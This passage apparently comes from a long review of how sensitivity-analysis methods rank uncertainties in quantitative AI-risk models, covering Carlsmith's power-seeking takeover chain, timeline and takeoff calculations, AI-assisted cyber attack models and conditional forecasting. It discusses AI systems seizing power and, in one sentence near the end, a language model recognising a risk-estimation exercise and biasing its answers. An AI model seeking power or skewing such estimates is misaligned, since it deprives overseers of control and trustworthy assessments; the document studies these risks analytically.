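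Every premise has the same structural position, so position cannot explain either ranking. Each of the n premises is decisive only when all the others hold, which gives it a structural importance of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An analyst who drew the chain as a diagram and counted links might still rank the middle premises above those at the ends, but this would reflect only the order in which someone wrote them down, which doesn't affect the product.

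The choice between P and ln P can also change which input ranks first. Suppose one premise has a 90% chance of having probability 50% and a 10% chance of having probability 0.01%, while another's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The first premise accounts for 84% of the variance of ln P, because it might make the risk thousands of times smaller. For P itself, the second has a first-order index of 78%, against 14% for the first. Studying the first premise is therefore more useful for judging whether the risk is negligible, while studying the second is more useful for estimating the expected number of deaths, which is proportional to P.

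### Comparing whole distributions

Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, objects that variance is only one summary of what an analyst knows about the output. The alternative, called delta, compares the entire probability distribution before and after learning an input:

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

To calculate delta for an input, the analyst draws the probability curve of the output with every input uncertain, then fixes that input at a single value and draws the curve again. Half the area between the two curves measures how much the distribution has changed. Delta is the average of this figure over all the values the input might take. It is zero if knowing the input would not change the output's distribution, and it cannot exceed one.

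Suppose that having many AI developers always leads to 50 units of harm, while having a single developer leads to either 0 or 100 units with equal probability. The average harm is 50 in both cases, so the number of developers has a first-order Sobol index of zero. But if the two cases are equally likely, the number of developers has a delta of 0.5, because learning which case holds greatly changes the distribution of harm. That difference matters to a government that could survive 50 units of harm but not 100, since only the single-developer case could lead to 100.

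Borgonovo compared delta with variance-based indices on a standard test function and a probabilistic safety model. The least important inputs were the same under each measure, but the ranking of the most important ones differed. This supports using any of these measures to remove inputs from a long list, but gives less reason to trust a single measure to pick the most important input.

*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends delta to outputs that are not continuous, such as whether a catastrophe happens. For a yes-or-no outcome, delta is the average amount the probability changes when the analyst learns the input's value. In the racing example, it is the 9.6 points calculated earlier. Delta is always low for rare outcomes. With a 13% risk, even learning everything that determines the outcome would change the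 probability by only 22.6 points on average, so 9.6 points is about 42% of the maximum.

### Sharing credit between inputs that move together

Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs depend on one another, because the variance no longer divides neatly into separate parts. Shapley effects deal with this by borrowing a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among members of a team. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one by one in every possible order. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount by which learning it increases the share of variance explained:

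Shᵢ = Σᵤ [|u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] × [c(u ∪ {i}) − c(u)]

Here d is the number of inputs, u is a set of inputs the analyst already knows, |u| is its size, and c(u) is the share of variance that the set explains. The sum covers every set that leaves out input i. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 100%.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) works through a case in which the output equals one input, and a second input is correlated with the first but doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose risk depends only on safety investment, and racing has a correlation of 0.8 with investment. Racing explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance if the analyst learns about it first, but adds nothing if the analyst already knows investment. Racing's Shapley effect is the average of 64% and zero, or 32%, and investment's is the remaining 68%.

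Racing's total Sobol index is zero because the formula doesn't use racing. Both scores are correct because they measure different things. Racing is worth observing if nobody can measure investment directly, but changing it while investment stays the same would have no effect on the risk. The 32% therefore doesn't measure the benefit of preventing a race.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects also cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. If a catastrophe requires both a race and low investment, and the two are independent, each has a Shapley effect of 50%. If the risk depends on investment alone but racing is perfectly correlated with it, each also has a Shapley effect of 50%. Preventing the race would prevent the catastrophe in the first case but might have no effect in the second.

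### Finding where a policy fails

Scenario discovery is a way to find the conditions in which a particular plan fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes it as a step in robust decision-making, a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty. The analyst runs a model with many combinations of inputs, marks the runs in which the policy performs badly, and searches for a simple rule that identifies those runs.

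The usual search algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side to raise the proportion of failures among the runs that remain. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, explains that the resulting boxes are easy to understand because each is a list of input ranges, but that PRIM may perform poorly when each simulation takes a lot of computation. Arzamasov therefore trains a statistical model on a limited number of runs and uses it to label many more, which reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average.

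Suppose a government considers light regulation acceptable if the risk in the three-premise model is at most 10%. With the ranges used earlier, about 32% of runs exceed that limit. The rule "misalignment is above 50%" covers 87% of these runs, and 83% of all runs that fit the rule exceed the limit. The government learns from this rule which threshold to watch, whereas from a Sobol index of 89% it learns only that misalignment matters.

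The 83% depends on how the analyst chose the runs, so it is not a forecast. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), researchers in robust decision-making list many states of the world without ranking how likely they are. The rule also applies to only one policy and one risk limit, so the analyst would have to search again if the government tightened regulation or tolerated a 15% risk.

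### Ranges, dependence and missing routes

The person who sets the input ranges can decide the ranking. If the analyst narrows misalignment's range from 10–70% to 35–45%, its tornado bar shrinks from 12 points to 2, and containment ranks first. Containment's first-order Sobol index rises from 6% to 56%, although nothing about containment has changed. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* warns that modellers may "massage" input uncertainties to avoid an inconveniently wide result. An honest analyst who is overconfident about a favourite subject can have the same effect by setting its range too narrow.

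Assuming independence causes a less visible error. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier premises, as in the three-premise model, but the analyst's errors in estimating them can still be correlated. Someone who underestimates how readily AI systems deceive people may underestimate both misalignment and the difficulty of containment. Suppose two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average product is 25% if the errors are independent, but 41% if both probabilities are always high or low together. Positive correlation also widens the spread of the result. With six premises that are equally uncertain on a log scale and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance of ln P is 3.5 times what the independent formula gives.

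The Birnbaum measure also becomes ambiguous when components depend on one another. Miziuła and Navarro show in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions which agree for independent components then measure different things. In the earlier banana example, eating a banana scores 53 points if the analyst compares observed days when Cheryl did and didn't eat one, and zero if someone controls whether she eats one.

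Structural uncertainty is harder to deal with, because each index describes only the model that produced it. Suppose the analyst has overlooked a second way to lose control, in which governments and companies gradually hand decisions to AI without any system seizing power. Its probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, independently of the first route. When the analyst adds this route to the model, its first-order index is 72%, and misalignment's falls from 89% to 25%. The analyst could not have detected the omission from the original results, because the indices and interactions add up to 100% with or without the second route.

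Nuclear regulators faced this problem long ago. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It warned that incomplete treatment of fires, shutdowns and human performance would distort the rankings, and that a group of components could be significant even if no single component in it was. The committee wanted the experts who classify components to see the results of alternative approaches. AI modellers could do something similar by building several models with different routes to catastrophe and checking which inputs rank high in most of them. They would still miss any route that none of them had thought of, and they have no equivalent of the working reactors that nuclear engineers can inspect.

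### Can ignorance have a probability?

Lohn's view that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk leads to a more basic objection, which is that Sobol indices, delta and Shapley effects all need a probability distribution for every input. An expert may say only that the probability of misalignment is between 10% and 70%, without saying how likely each value is. If the analyst treats every value in that range as equally likely, the average risk is 8%. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the value instead lowers the average to about 6.2%, although the expert has supplied no new information.

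Lohn illustrates evidence theory with a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because we know one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because we know two sides are blank. These lower and upper bounds are called Belief and Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the three visible sides, but that figure doesn't show how much we don't know. Possibility theory, which Lohn mentions without developing, instead grades how readily each value could be true, and the grades don't have to add up to one.

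An analyst can also rank the inputs using only their bounds, without assuming the shape of any distribution. In the three-premise model, the bounds give a risk between 1.4% and 18.9%, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Fixing misalignment at 40% narrows the gap to 5.2 points, while fixing containment at 25% leaves 14 points and fixing deployment at 80% leaves 15.2, so misalignment still ranks first.

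Combining the judgments of several experts is harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign their remaining weight to "don't know", their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If they assign it to "no catastrophe" instead, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The difference between the two cases is a good reason to ask experts how much they don't know. Because the rules disagree, the analyst also has to choose one, and Lohn acknowledges that having many rules, which sometimes give strange results, is an important shortcoming. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always valid bounds on a probability when experts conflict.

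The main reply is that people who have to act need to weigh the possibilities somehow. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costing 5 units would eliminate the risk in the three-premise model. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5%, but the bounds run from 1.4% to 18.9%. A government that plans for the worst case will take it and one that plans for the best case won't, but each has put all its weight on one end of the range without giving a reason.

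Straub and colleagues accept the difference between randomness and ignorance but see no reason why probabilities can't represent both. One can treat a probability as a personal degree of belief or as a practical tool for choosing the action with the best expected result. Straub and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate in the model so that analysts can rank the inputs that research could clarify and leave out pure chance. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

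The reply is convincing when the decision changes somewhere between the bounds, but often it doesn't. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth buying at every risk between 1.4% and 18.9%, and if it costs 20 units, it isn't worth buying at any risk in that range. An analyst can therefore start with bounds and argue about distributions only if the choice depends on them.

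## What probabilistic models of AI risk find decisive

Few researchers have written a complete quantitative model of AI risk. Most of these models multiply a series of probabilities or quantities, and that structure partly determines how the uncertainties rank before anyone estimates an input.

The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Its estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but its structure is still a useful starting point.

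### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argued that this kind of catastrophe requires six things to be true, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that can make plans and understand their own position in the world.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Risk if this premise were certain | The same, once the top two are settled |
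|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | – |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% | – |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 12.8% | 24.7% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% | 24.7% |
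| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 10.4% |

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The third column gives each premise's Birnbaum measure. Alignment difficulty and escalation to humanity's permanent loss of power tie for first, only because Carlsmith gave both the lowest probability, 40%.

The top two premises are now nearly settled. Companies already build and sell AI agents, so the incentives are plain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign uncovered in November 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group let AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations. With more than four decades left until 2070, only a deliberate ban or a disaster seems likely to stop developers from building the systems Carlsmith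 had in mind.

Setting both premises to 100% raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9%. It also multiplies the scores of the other four premises by 1.92, so their order doesn't change. In any such chain, news about one premise can make the others more urgent, but it can't reorder them by this measure unless it also changes their probabilities.

Forecasters can drop a premise from their list once it is settled, but policymakers can't, because the risk can still depend on it. In this model, the risk would fall from 9.9% to zero if governments somehow prevented anyone from building such systems.

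### When the premises are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability, which isn't enough to determine which premise is most worth researching. An analyst also needs to know how far each probability could plausibly be from his estimate.

Suppose each of the four open premises has two possible probabilities, equally likely, that average to Carlsmith's figure. Alignment difficulty is 10% or 70%, permanent loss of power is 20% or 60%, damaging power-seeking is 50% or 80%, and the final premise is 90% or 100%. These values are invented. Their 16 combinations give risks from 0.9% to 33.6%.

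Alignment difficulty now separates the safer worlds from the more dangerous ones. The risk is below 5% in all eight combinations where alignment difficulty is set to its low value, and above 6% in all the others. Alignment difficulty no longer ties with permanent loss of power because it has the wider range.

But the tie returns if a government only cares whether the risk exceeds 12%. It does so in only four combinations, where alignment difficulty and permanent loss of power both have their high values. Learning that either is low rules out a risk above 12%, but a high value for one doesn't settle the question without the other. The best question to research therefore depends on the government's risk threshold.

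The average risk across the 16 combinations is still 9.9%, but half of them are below 5%. The relative gap between the average and the median grows with the number of uncertain premises. In a chain of six premises, each equally likely to be 20%, 60% or 100%, the average risk is 4.7%, but the median is only 1.4%, and about two-thirds of the combinations are below 3%. One low value makes the whole product small, and high values elsewhere cannot offset it because no probability can exceed 100%.

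It is tempting to conclude that uncertainty makes AI safer. It doesn't, as the formula for the average of a product shows:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

If the errors in two estimates are independent, their covariance is zero, so the average risk stays the same however uncertain each estimate is. This average is generally the better guide to how much to spend on prevention, because a few dangerous combinations account for much of the expected harm. The median is more useful for planning research. If risk is low in most plausible worlds, a study that could identify which kind we live in might save a great deal of money on precautions.

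### Chains are one structure among several

Carlsmith's model is built from what has to go wrong, but an analyst could instead model what has to go right. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if six safeguards all work, and the probability that each works is equally likely to be 20%, 60% or 100%. The average risk is then 95.3% and the median is 98.6%. The inputs have the same spread as in the first model, but the uncertainty now makes the median look hopeless instead of reassuring.

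One model is a chain of dangers, in which a success at any step prevents the catastrophe, and the other is a chain of safeguards, in which any single failure causes it. Rewording the premises cannot settle which model is right, because they make different assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen.

The ranking rule changes too. If there are several independent routes to catastrophe with probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, the total risk is

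P = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

and the derivative with respect to one route is

∂P/∂rᵢ = (1 − P)/(1 − rᵢ)

Closing the most likely route reduces total risk the most, whereas in Carlsmith's chain the least likely premise always ranks first. If three routes have probabilities of 30%, 10% and 5%, the total risk is about 40%. Closing the 30% route lowers it to 14.5%, while closing the 5% route lowers it to 37%.

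A more realistic model would combine the two forms. Each route would have its own chain of premises, and the routes would share some of them. If misalignment appears in every route, it may be decisive for the total risk even if it isn't the least likely premise in any single chain.

A model's structure also determines which variables it includes. Carlsmith's premises are that "some" systems seek and gain power, so the number of attempts is not a variable. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, one attempt gives a risk of 5% and ten attempts give about 40%. The number of developers running dangerous systems would then be a leading candidate for the most important input. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since defenders learn from failures and many systems share the same flaws.

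Time makes a similar difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until somebody finds a lasting solution to alignment, which takes ten years. The total risk is 9.6%. If the solution could take anywhere from five to 30 years, the risk ranges from 4.9% to 26%. If it still takes ten years but the annual chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the risk ranges from 4.9% to 18.3%. With these invented ranges, the date of the solution matters more than the annual chance, but a static chain omits it. An analyst using the chain would have to include the date in the probability that alignment is difficult, and then couldn't distinguish a policy that gives researchers more time from a discovery that makes alignment easier.

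### Timelines and takeoff

AI timeline models estimate when systems will reach a certain level of capability, and takeoff models estimate how quickly those systems will improve after that. Both depend on growth rates, and a small change in a rate can affect the estimate more than a large change in other inputs.

A simple timeline model extrapolates the length of task that AI systems can complete:

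waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required length / current length)

In February 2026, the Government Office for Science put the length of software tasks AI can complete at 12 hours. If AI can automate AI research once it can complete tasks of about 570 hours, and the length doubles every four months, getting there takes 5.6 doublings, or about 22 months. Doubling the required length would add only four months to the wait, while a doubling time of eight months would add 22.

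The required length affects the date less than the doubling time does because it enters through a logarithm, but it can still account for more of the uncertainty if estimates of it vary enough. Estimates that span a factor of 1,000 move the date by 40 months, while doubling times of three to six months move it by 17. Disagreement about how much capability is "enough" may therefore matter more than disagreement about the trend.

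For takeoff, suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months and each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. If AI speeds up AI research faster than the remaining problems get harder, f is below 1 and progress accelerates; in the reverse case, f is above 1 and progress slows.

The time needed for ten doublings depends much more on the feedback parameter f than on the length of the first doubling. Ten doublings take 40 months when f is 1, 18 months when it is 0.8, and 104 months when it is 1.2. Shortening or lengthening the first doubling by 20% changes the total only to 32 or 48 months.

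Over the first two doublings, however, the length of the first doubling matters more than f. The same range for the first doubling changes the total by 3.2 months, while the same range for f changes it by 1.6. Data from the beginning of a takeoff may therefore show its current speed quite well but provide little information about f, which determines how far the takeoff goes. These are toy calculations, and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data could change f during the takeoff.

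### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

Modellers have more evidence about crime than about an AI takeover. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the expected harm from specific attacks. The team chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. It breaks each scenario into measurable factors and estimates the harm without AI. It then chooses indicators of AI capability, such as scores on standard tests, and asks experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score. Finally, it runs a simulation that combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

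Murray and colleagues have tested the method mostly on cyber attacks, but they also intend it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim it suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The method is partly meant to find the largest sources of uncertainty, so that researchers know where more testing would help most.

The main application is a companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies, and include ransomware, data theft and attacks on infrastructure. Each model has the same basic form:

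annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success, much like Carlsmith's estimate, is the product of the probabilities that an attacker completes each necessary tactic given success at the previous one. The tactics, such as getting into a network or gaining higher access rights, come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour.

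The team compared attackers without AI to attackers using either the best systems of October 2025 or a hypothetical system that could complete the hardest tasks selected from two cyber tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The 2025 setting is already dated. The best results the team used for it were 55% of tasks completed on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. This scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so for the other eight scenarios the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

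### Which factors AI increases most

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the rise in expected damage among the four factors. Because the model multiplies these factors, they worked with logarithms, which makes each factor's share proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it increased.

For example, suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.1, the chance of success by 2 and the damage per success by 1.2. Total damage rises about fourfold. The chance of success accounts for 50% of the increase, attackers for 29%, damage per success for 13% and attempts for 7%.

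In the study, no single factor contributed most to the change in every scenario. A factor that drove most of the change in one scenario could contribute little in another, or even reduce the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In explaining their estimates, the simulated experts mentioned that running more attacks raises the risk of attracting the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure to do it.

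Within the chance of success, five tactics tended to contribute more than the rest: getting into a network, running malicious code, moving between machines, gaining higher access rights, and doing the final damage. Even this pattern was inconsistent, and the contribution from getting into a network was sometimes negative.

The negative results deserve some suspicion. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to 2025 AI. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools might slow these attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones in the no-AI baseline, and this difference accounts for part of the apparent fall.

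### "All factors matter similarly" as a finding

Murray and colleagues also used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of the result changes once the analyst learns an input's value, to test which factors contributed most to the uncertainty in total damage. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution, and concluded that all four contributed similarly.

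This finding matters for research funding. Suppose four independent factors each account for a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of damage. Learning one of them exactly would reduce the standard deviation by only 13%, and learning two would reduce it by 29%. In that case, no study of a single factor would be decisive, and a funder might do better to pay for modest improvements in the evidence on all four.

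Because the model multiplies its factors, a ranking that puts them about level mostly means that the estimators were about equally unsure of each one. A policy could still do more by acting on one factor than another, and the Shapley results suggest that the best target varies with the kind of attack.

There are several reasons to doubt that the factors matter equally. One is that the stated reasoning supports only a weaker conclusion, that no single factor explains the distribution. That would also be true if four factors accounted for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the uncertainty.

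The simulation may also make the factors' scores more similar. Each run takes every factor from the same expert, which sensibly preserves the links between that expert's answers. But learning one factor then helps identify the expert, and so helps predict the other factors. If one expert gave high numbers throughout and another gave low ones, learning any factor would reveal the other three, and all four would get equally high scores.

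The ranking may also reflect the use of a language model as the expert in eight of the nine scenarios. In the scenario that both humans and the model assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. A ranking based on human answers to all nine scenarios might therefore have put the number of attackers or the amount of damage first. Murray and colleagues point out that the difference between quantities and probabilities could partly be an effect of scale, since a probability cannot exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no such limit.

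The most important input might be missing from the model. The study assumes that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities, because determined criminals have so far got around safeguards. It acknowledges that the model could include another factor, the chance of getting unrestricted access. Suppose the highest plausible value of each of the four existing factors is three times the lowest, and the chance of access could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If all five are independent and evenly spread on a log scale, access would account for 65% of the log-scale variance in the damage that AI makes possible.

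The models also leave out most of what defenders might do. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but if defenders caught up, the speed of their response could matter more than any of the four factors. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism, which is also the right way to read the rankings.

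### What a Bayesian network could rank

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node with several possible states, and arrows show which variables directly influence the probabilities of others. The nine cyber models are simple Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues propose larger ones to judge whether AI has pushed cyber risk past the level that society should tolerate.

The case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away information or access. AI can write convincing messages, tailor them to each victim and run whole campaigns automatically. The network would represent these effects as variables with measurable states. One illustrative node, the increase in phishing caused by AI, has four possible states, and their probabilities could depend on which AI tools are available and how well filters work. The network could combine test results, incident reports and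 expert judgement, and its estimates could be updated as evidence arrived.

Jackson and colleagues want to use such a network to identify which AI capability would pose the greatest threat if it advanced unexpectedly, and which defence would reduce the risk most. A simple list of risks cannot show either. They suggest varying the probabilities of the root nodes, which have no arrows pointing to them, and observing which changes affect the risk most.

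This procedure would leave out every variable in the middle of the network. Suppose access to AI raises the chance that phishing messages are convincing from 20% to 80%, and convincing messages raise the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 30%. Going from no access to certain access then raises the chance of a successful attack from 14% to 26%, or 12 points. Going from unconvincing to convincing messages raises it by 20 points. Only access would appear in a ranking of root nodes, although a filter that catches convincing messages might be the better policy. An analyst can include the middle variables by setting them directly, provided the arrows in the network represent causes.

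Investigators can also use the network to infer the likely causes of a breached threshold, but a likely cause is not always useful to act on. If nearly all attackers already have access to AI, they will have had it in nearly every breach and nearly every failed attack.

Larger networks need many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes, and experts would struggle to judge even a small part of them. Modellers can reduce this number by assuming that causes combine in a simple way, but then they have partly assumed which causes matter together.

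Networks and Monte Carlo simulation can both run on judgement when records are missing, and errors in that judgement carry through to the results. The nine cyber models, for example, use Monte Carlo simulation to draw values from a Bayesian network that experts and a language model filled in. Jackson and colleagues present networks as better suited to scarce data because, they say, Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical records, but the difference is smaller in practice.

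### What modellers think is missing

At a workshop, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance tried to list the unsolved problems in AI risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no agreement on which model structures, such as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, suit which kinds of AI risk. The choice is hard to reverse once modellers have started collecting estimates.

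Members of both cyber modelling teams co-wrote the paper, as did Lohn, who has argued for keeping ignorance separate from probability. Its criticisms therefore come largely from people who build these models and want them to succeed.

One criticism is that most models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra inputs needed to describe the links can be so uncertain that modelling them is not worthwhile. This is a good argument for small models, although they are simpler partly because they leave things out.

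Most models also describe one likely attack on a defender who doesn't adapt, while real attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. A modeller can add time steps or simulate each side's behaviour, but this adds many more uncertain inputs. Otherwise, modellers have to keep rebuilding the model, and workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

A set of scenarios includes only the dangers that someone thought to model, so the total may be a lower bound on the risk. Such omissions are tolerable when comparing two defences against the same attack, but not when declaring a system safe. The problem is worse for loss of control, which has no historical cases to draw on and no shared catalogue of steps like the one for cyber attacks.

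The workshop's main suggestion was to use several models instead of looking for a single best one. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues argue that this shared ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either estimate. They compare the approach to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that predict better.

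The comparison with weather forecasting is limited because forecasters can check their models every day, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to test models against. The weights would therefore have to come from judgement. Models can also agree because they share a mistake. Ten versions of Carlsmith's chain with different numbers would all rank the least likely premise first by its derivative, but that wouldn't be evidence that a chain is the right structure. Agreement is more convincing when the models have different structures, for example when one multiplies premises, another adds up separate routes and a third follows events over time.

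Because these models have no track record, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model at least behaves sensibly. Modellers could test whether the ranking of variables stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. They could also look for inputs that barely affect the result and therefore don't need accurate estimates. These tests can reveal a fragile ranking, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a stable ranking could still be wrong.

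Language models could supply the thousands of estimates that such tests require. But AI systems would then be estimating the dangers of AI systems, and a more capable model might recognise the exercise and bias its answers. Human specialists would need to check a sample, preferably by making their own estimates before seeing the model's.

The paper also argues that different questions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may want cautious upper estimates, while a company choosing between two safeguards needs a model that represents causes accurately. Using the top-ranked input from the regulator's model to answer the company's question, or the reverse, would be a mistake.

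The table sets out the rankings so far. The timeline and takeoff rows refer to the invented calculations above.

| Model | Outcome | Top-ranked input | Would another structure change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Alignment difficulty and permanent loss of power (tied, by derivative) | Yes. With separate routes, the likeliest route ranks first; with time included, the date of a solution may. |
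| Timeline calculation | Months until AI can automate AI research | Doubling time, for equal proportional changes | Possibly. Feedback from AI to research would make the doubling time itself change. |
| Takeoff calculation | Months needed for ten doublings of capability | Feedback between doublings | Yes. Physical limits could replace feedback as the main constraint. |
| Murray and colleagues, rise due to AI | Expected annual damage from cyber attacks | Differs by scenario; never attempts per attacker | Probably, if defenders respond. |
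| Murray and colleagues, uncertainty | Distribution of annual damage | None; the four factors score similarly | Yes, if the model includes doubt about access to AI. |
| Jackson and colleagues, proposed network | Crossing a cyber risk threshold | To be found by varying root nodes | Yes. Setting the middle variables directly could put one of them first. |

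## What forecasters say would change their minds

The models in the previous section needed a structure before they could rank uncertainties. Conditional forecasting doesn't, because analysts ask people how much the answer to a question would change their estimate of the risk. Forecasters can use whatever picture of the future they already have, and analysts can compare questions about treaties, revenue and pathogens without linking them in a diagram.

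### Scoring a question

The analyst needs three numbers from each forecaster: the probability of the outcome today, the probability if the answer to the question is yes, and the probability if it is no. In the racing example these are 13%, 25% and 5%. They imply that the forecaster gives a race a 40% chance, because no other weighting of 25% and 5% averages 13%. The expected belief change is

P(yes) × |P(outcome | yes) − P(outcome)| + P(no) × |P(outcome | no) − P(outcome)|

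which gives the 9.6 points calculated earlier. Possible rises contribute 4.8 points and possible falls the other 4.8. The two halves are always equal, since a forecaster who expected the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

Even a question about a terrible event scores zero for expected belief change if the answer would not alter the forecaster's estimate of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the two studies described here, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She also sees a 15% chance that a cyber attack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Such an attack would leave her estimate at 3%, so the question scores zero.

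The institute's main score measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of percentage points. For an old probability p and a new one q,

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The score averages this over the two possible answers and divides by H, the forecaster's initial uncertainty about the outcome:

score = [P(yes) × KL(P(outcome | yes), p) + P(no) × KL(P(outcome | no), p)] / H

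H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A question whose answer settled whether the outcome would happen would score 100%. The racing question scores 11%, but its delta was 42% of the maximum, so these percentages mean little unless the reader knows the formula.

Dividing by H, the forecaster's initial uncertainty, lets analysts compare forecasters who start far apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and would move to 6.2% on a yes or 29.7% on a no, and another who puts it at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Both think a yes has a 20% chance. The first expects to move by 7.5 percentage points and the second by less than one, but the first's question scores about 5% and the second's about 9.5%. The ranking therefore depends on whether the analyst measures the expected change in percentage points or the share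 of each person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. The institute calls its score "value of information", although the calculation doesn't include a decision.

### Seventy-five questions about extinction

To find questions worth scoring, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts) for about an hour each. Interviewees were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly raise that probability. Most named one event for each of three successive dates, and the team turned the suggestions into 75 questions.

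In a first round, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. In the main surveys, they rated 13 of these, with a suggested 20 minutes per question, along with ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated a few questions chosen at random. The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

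According to the superforecasters' answers, the interview questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant (p = .10).

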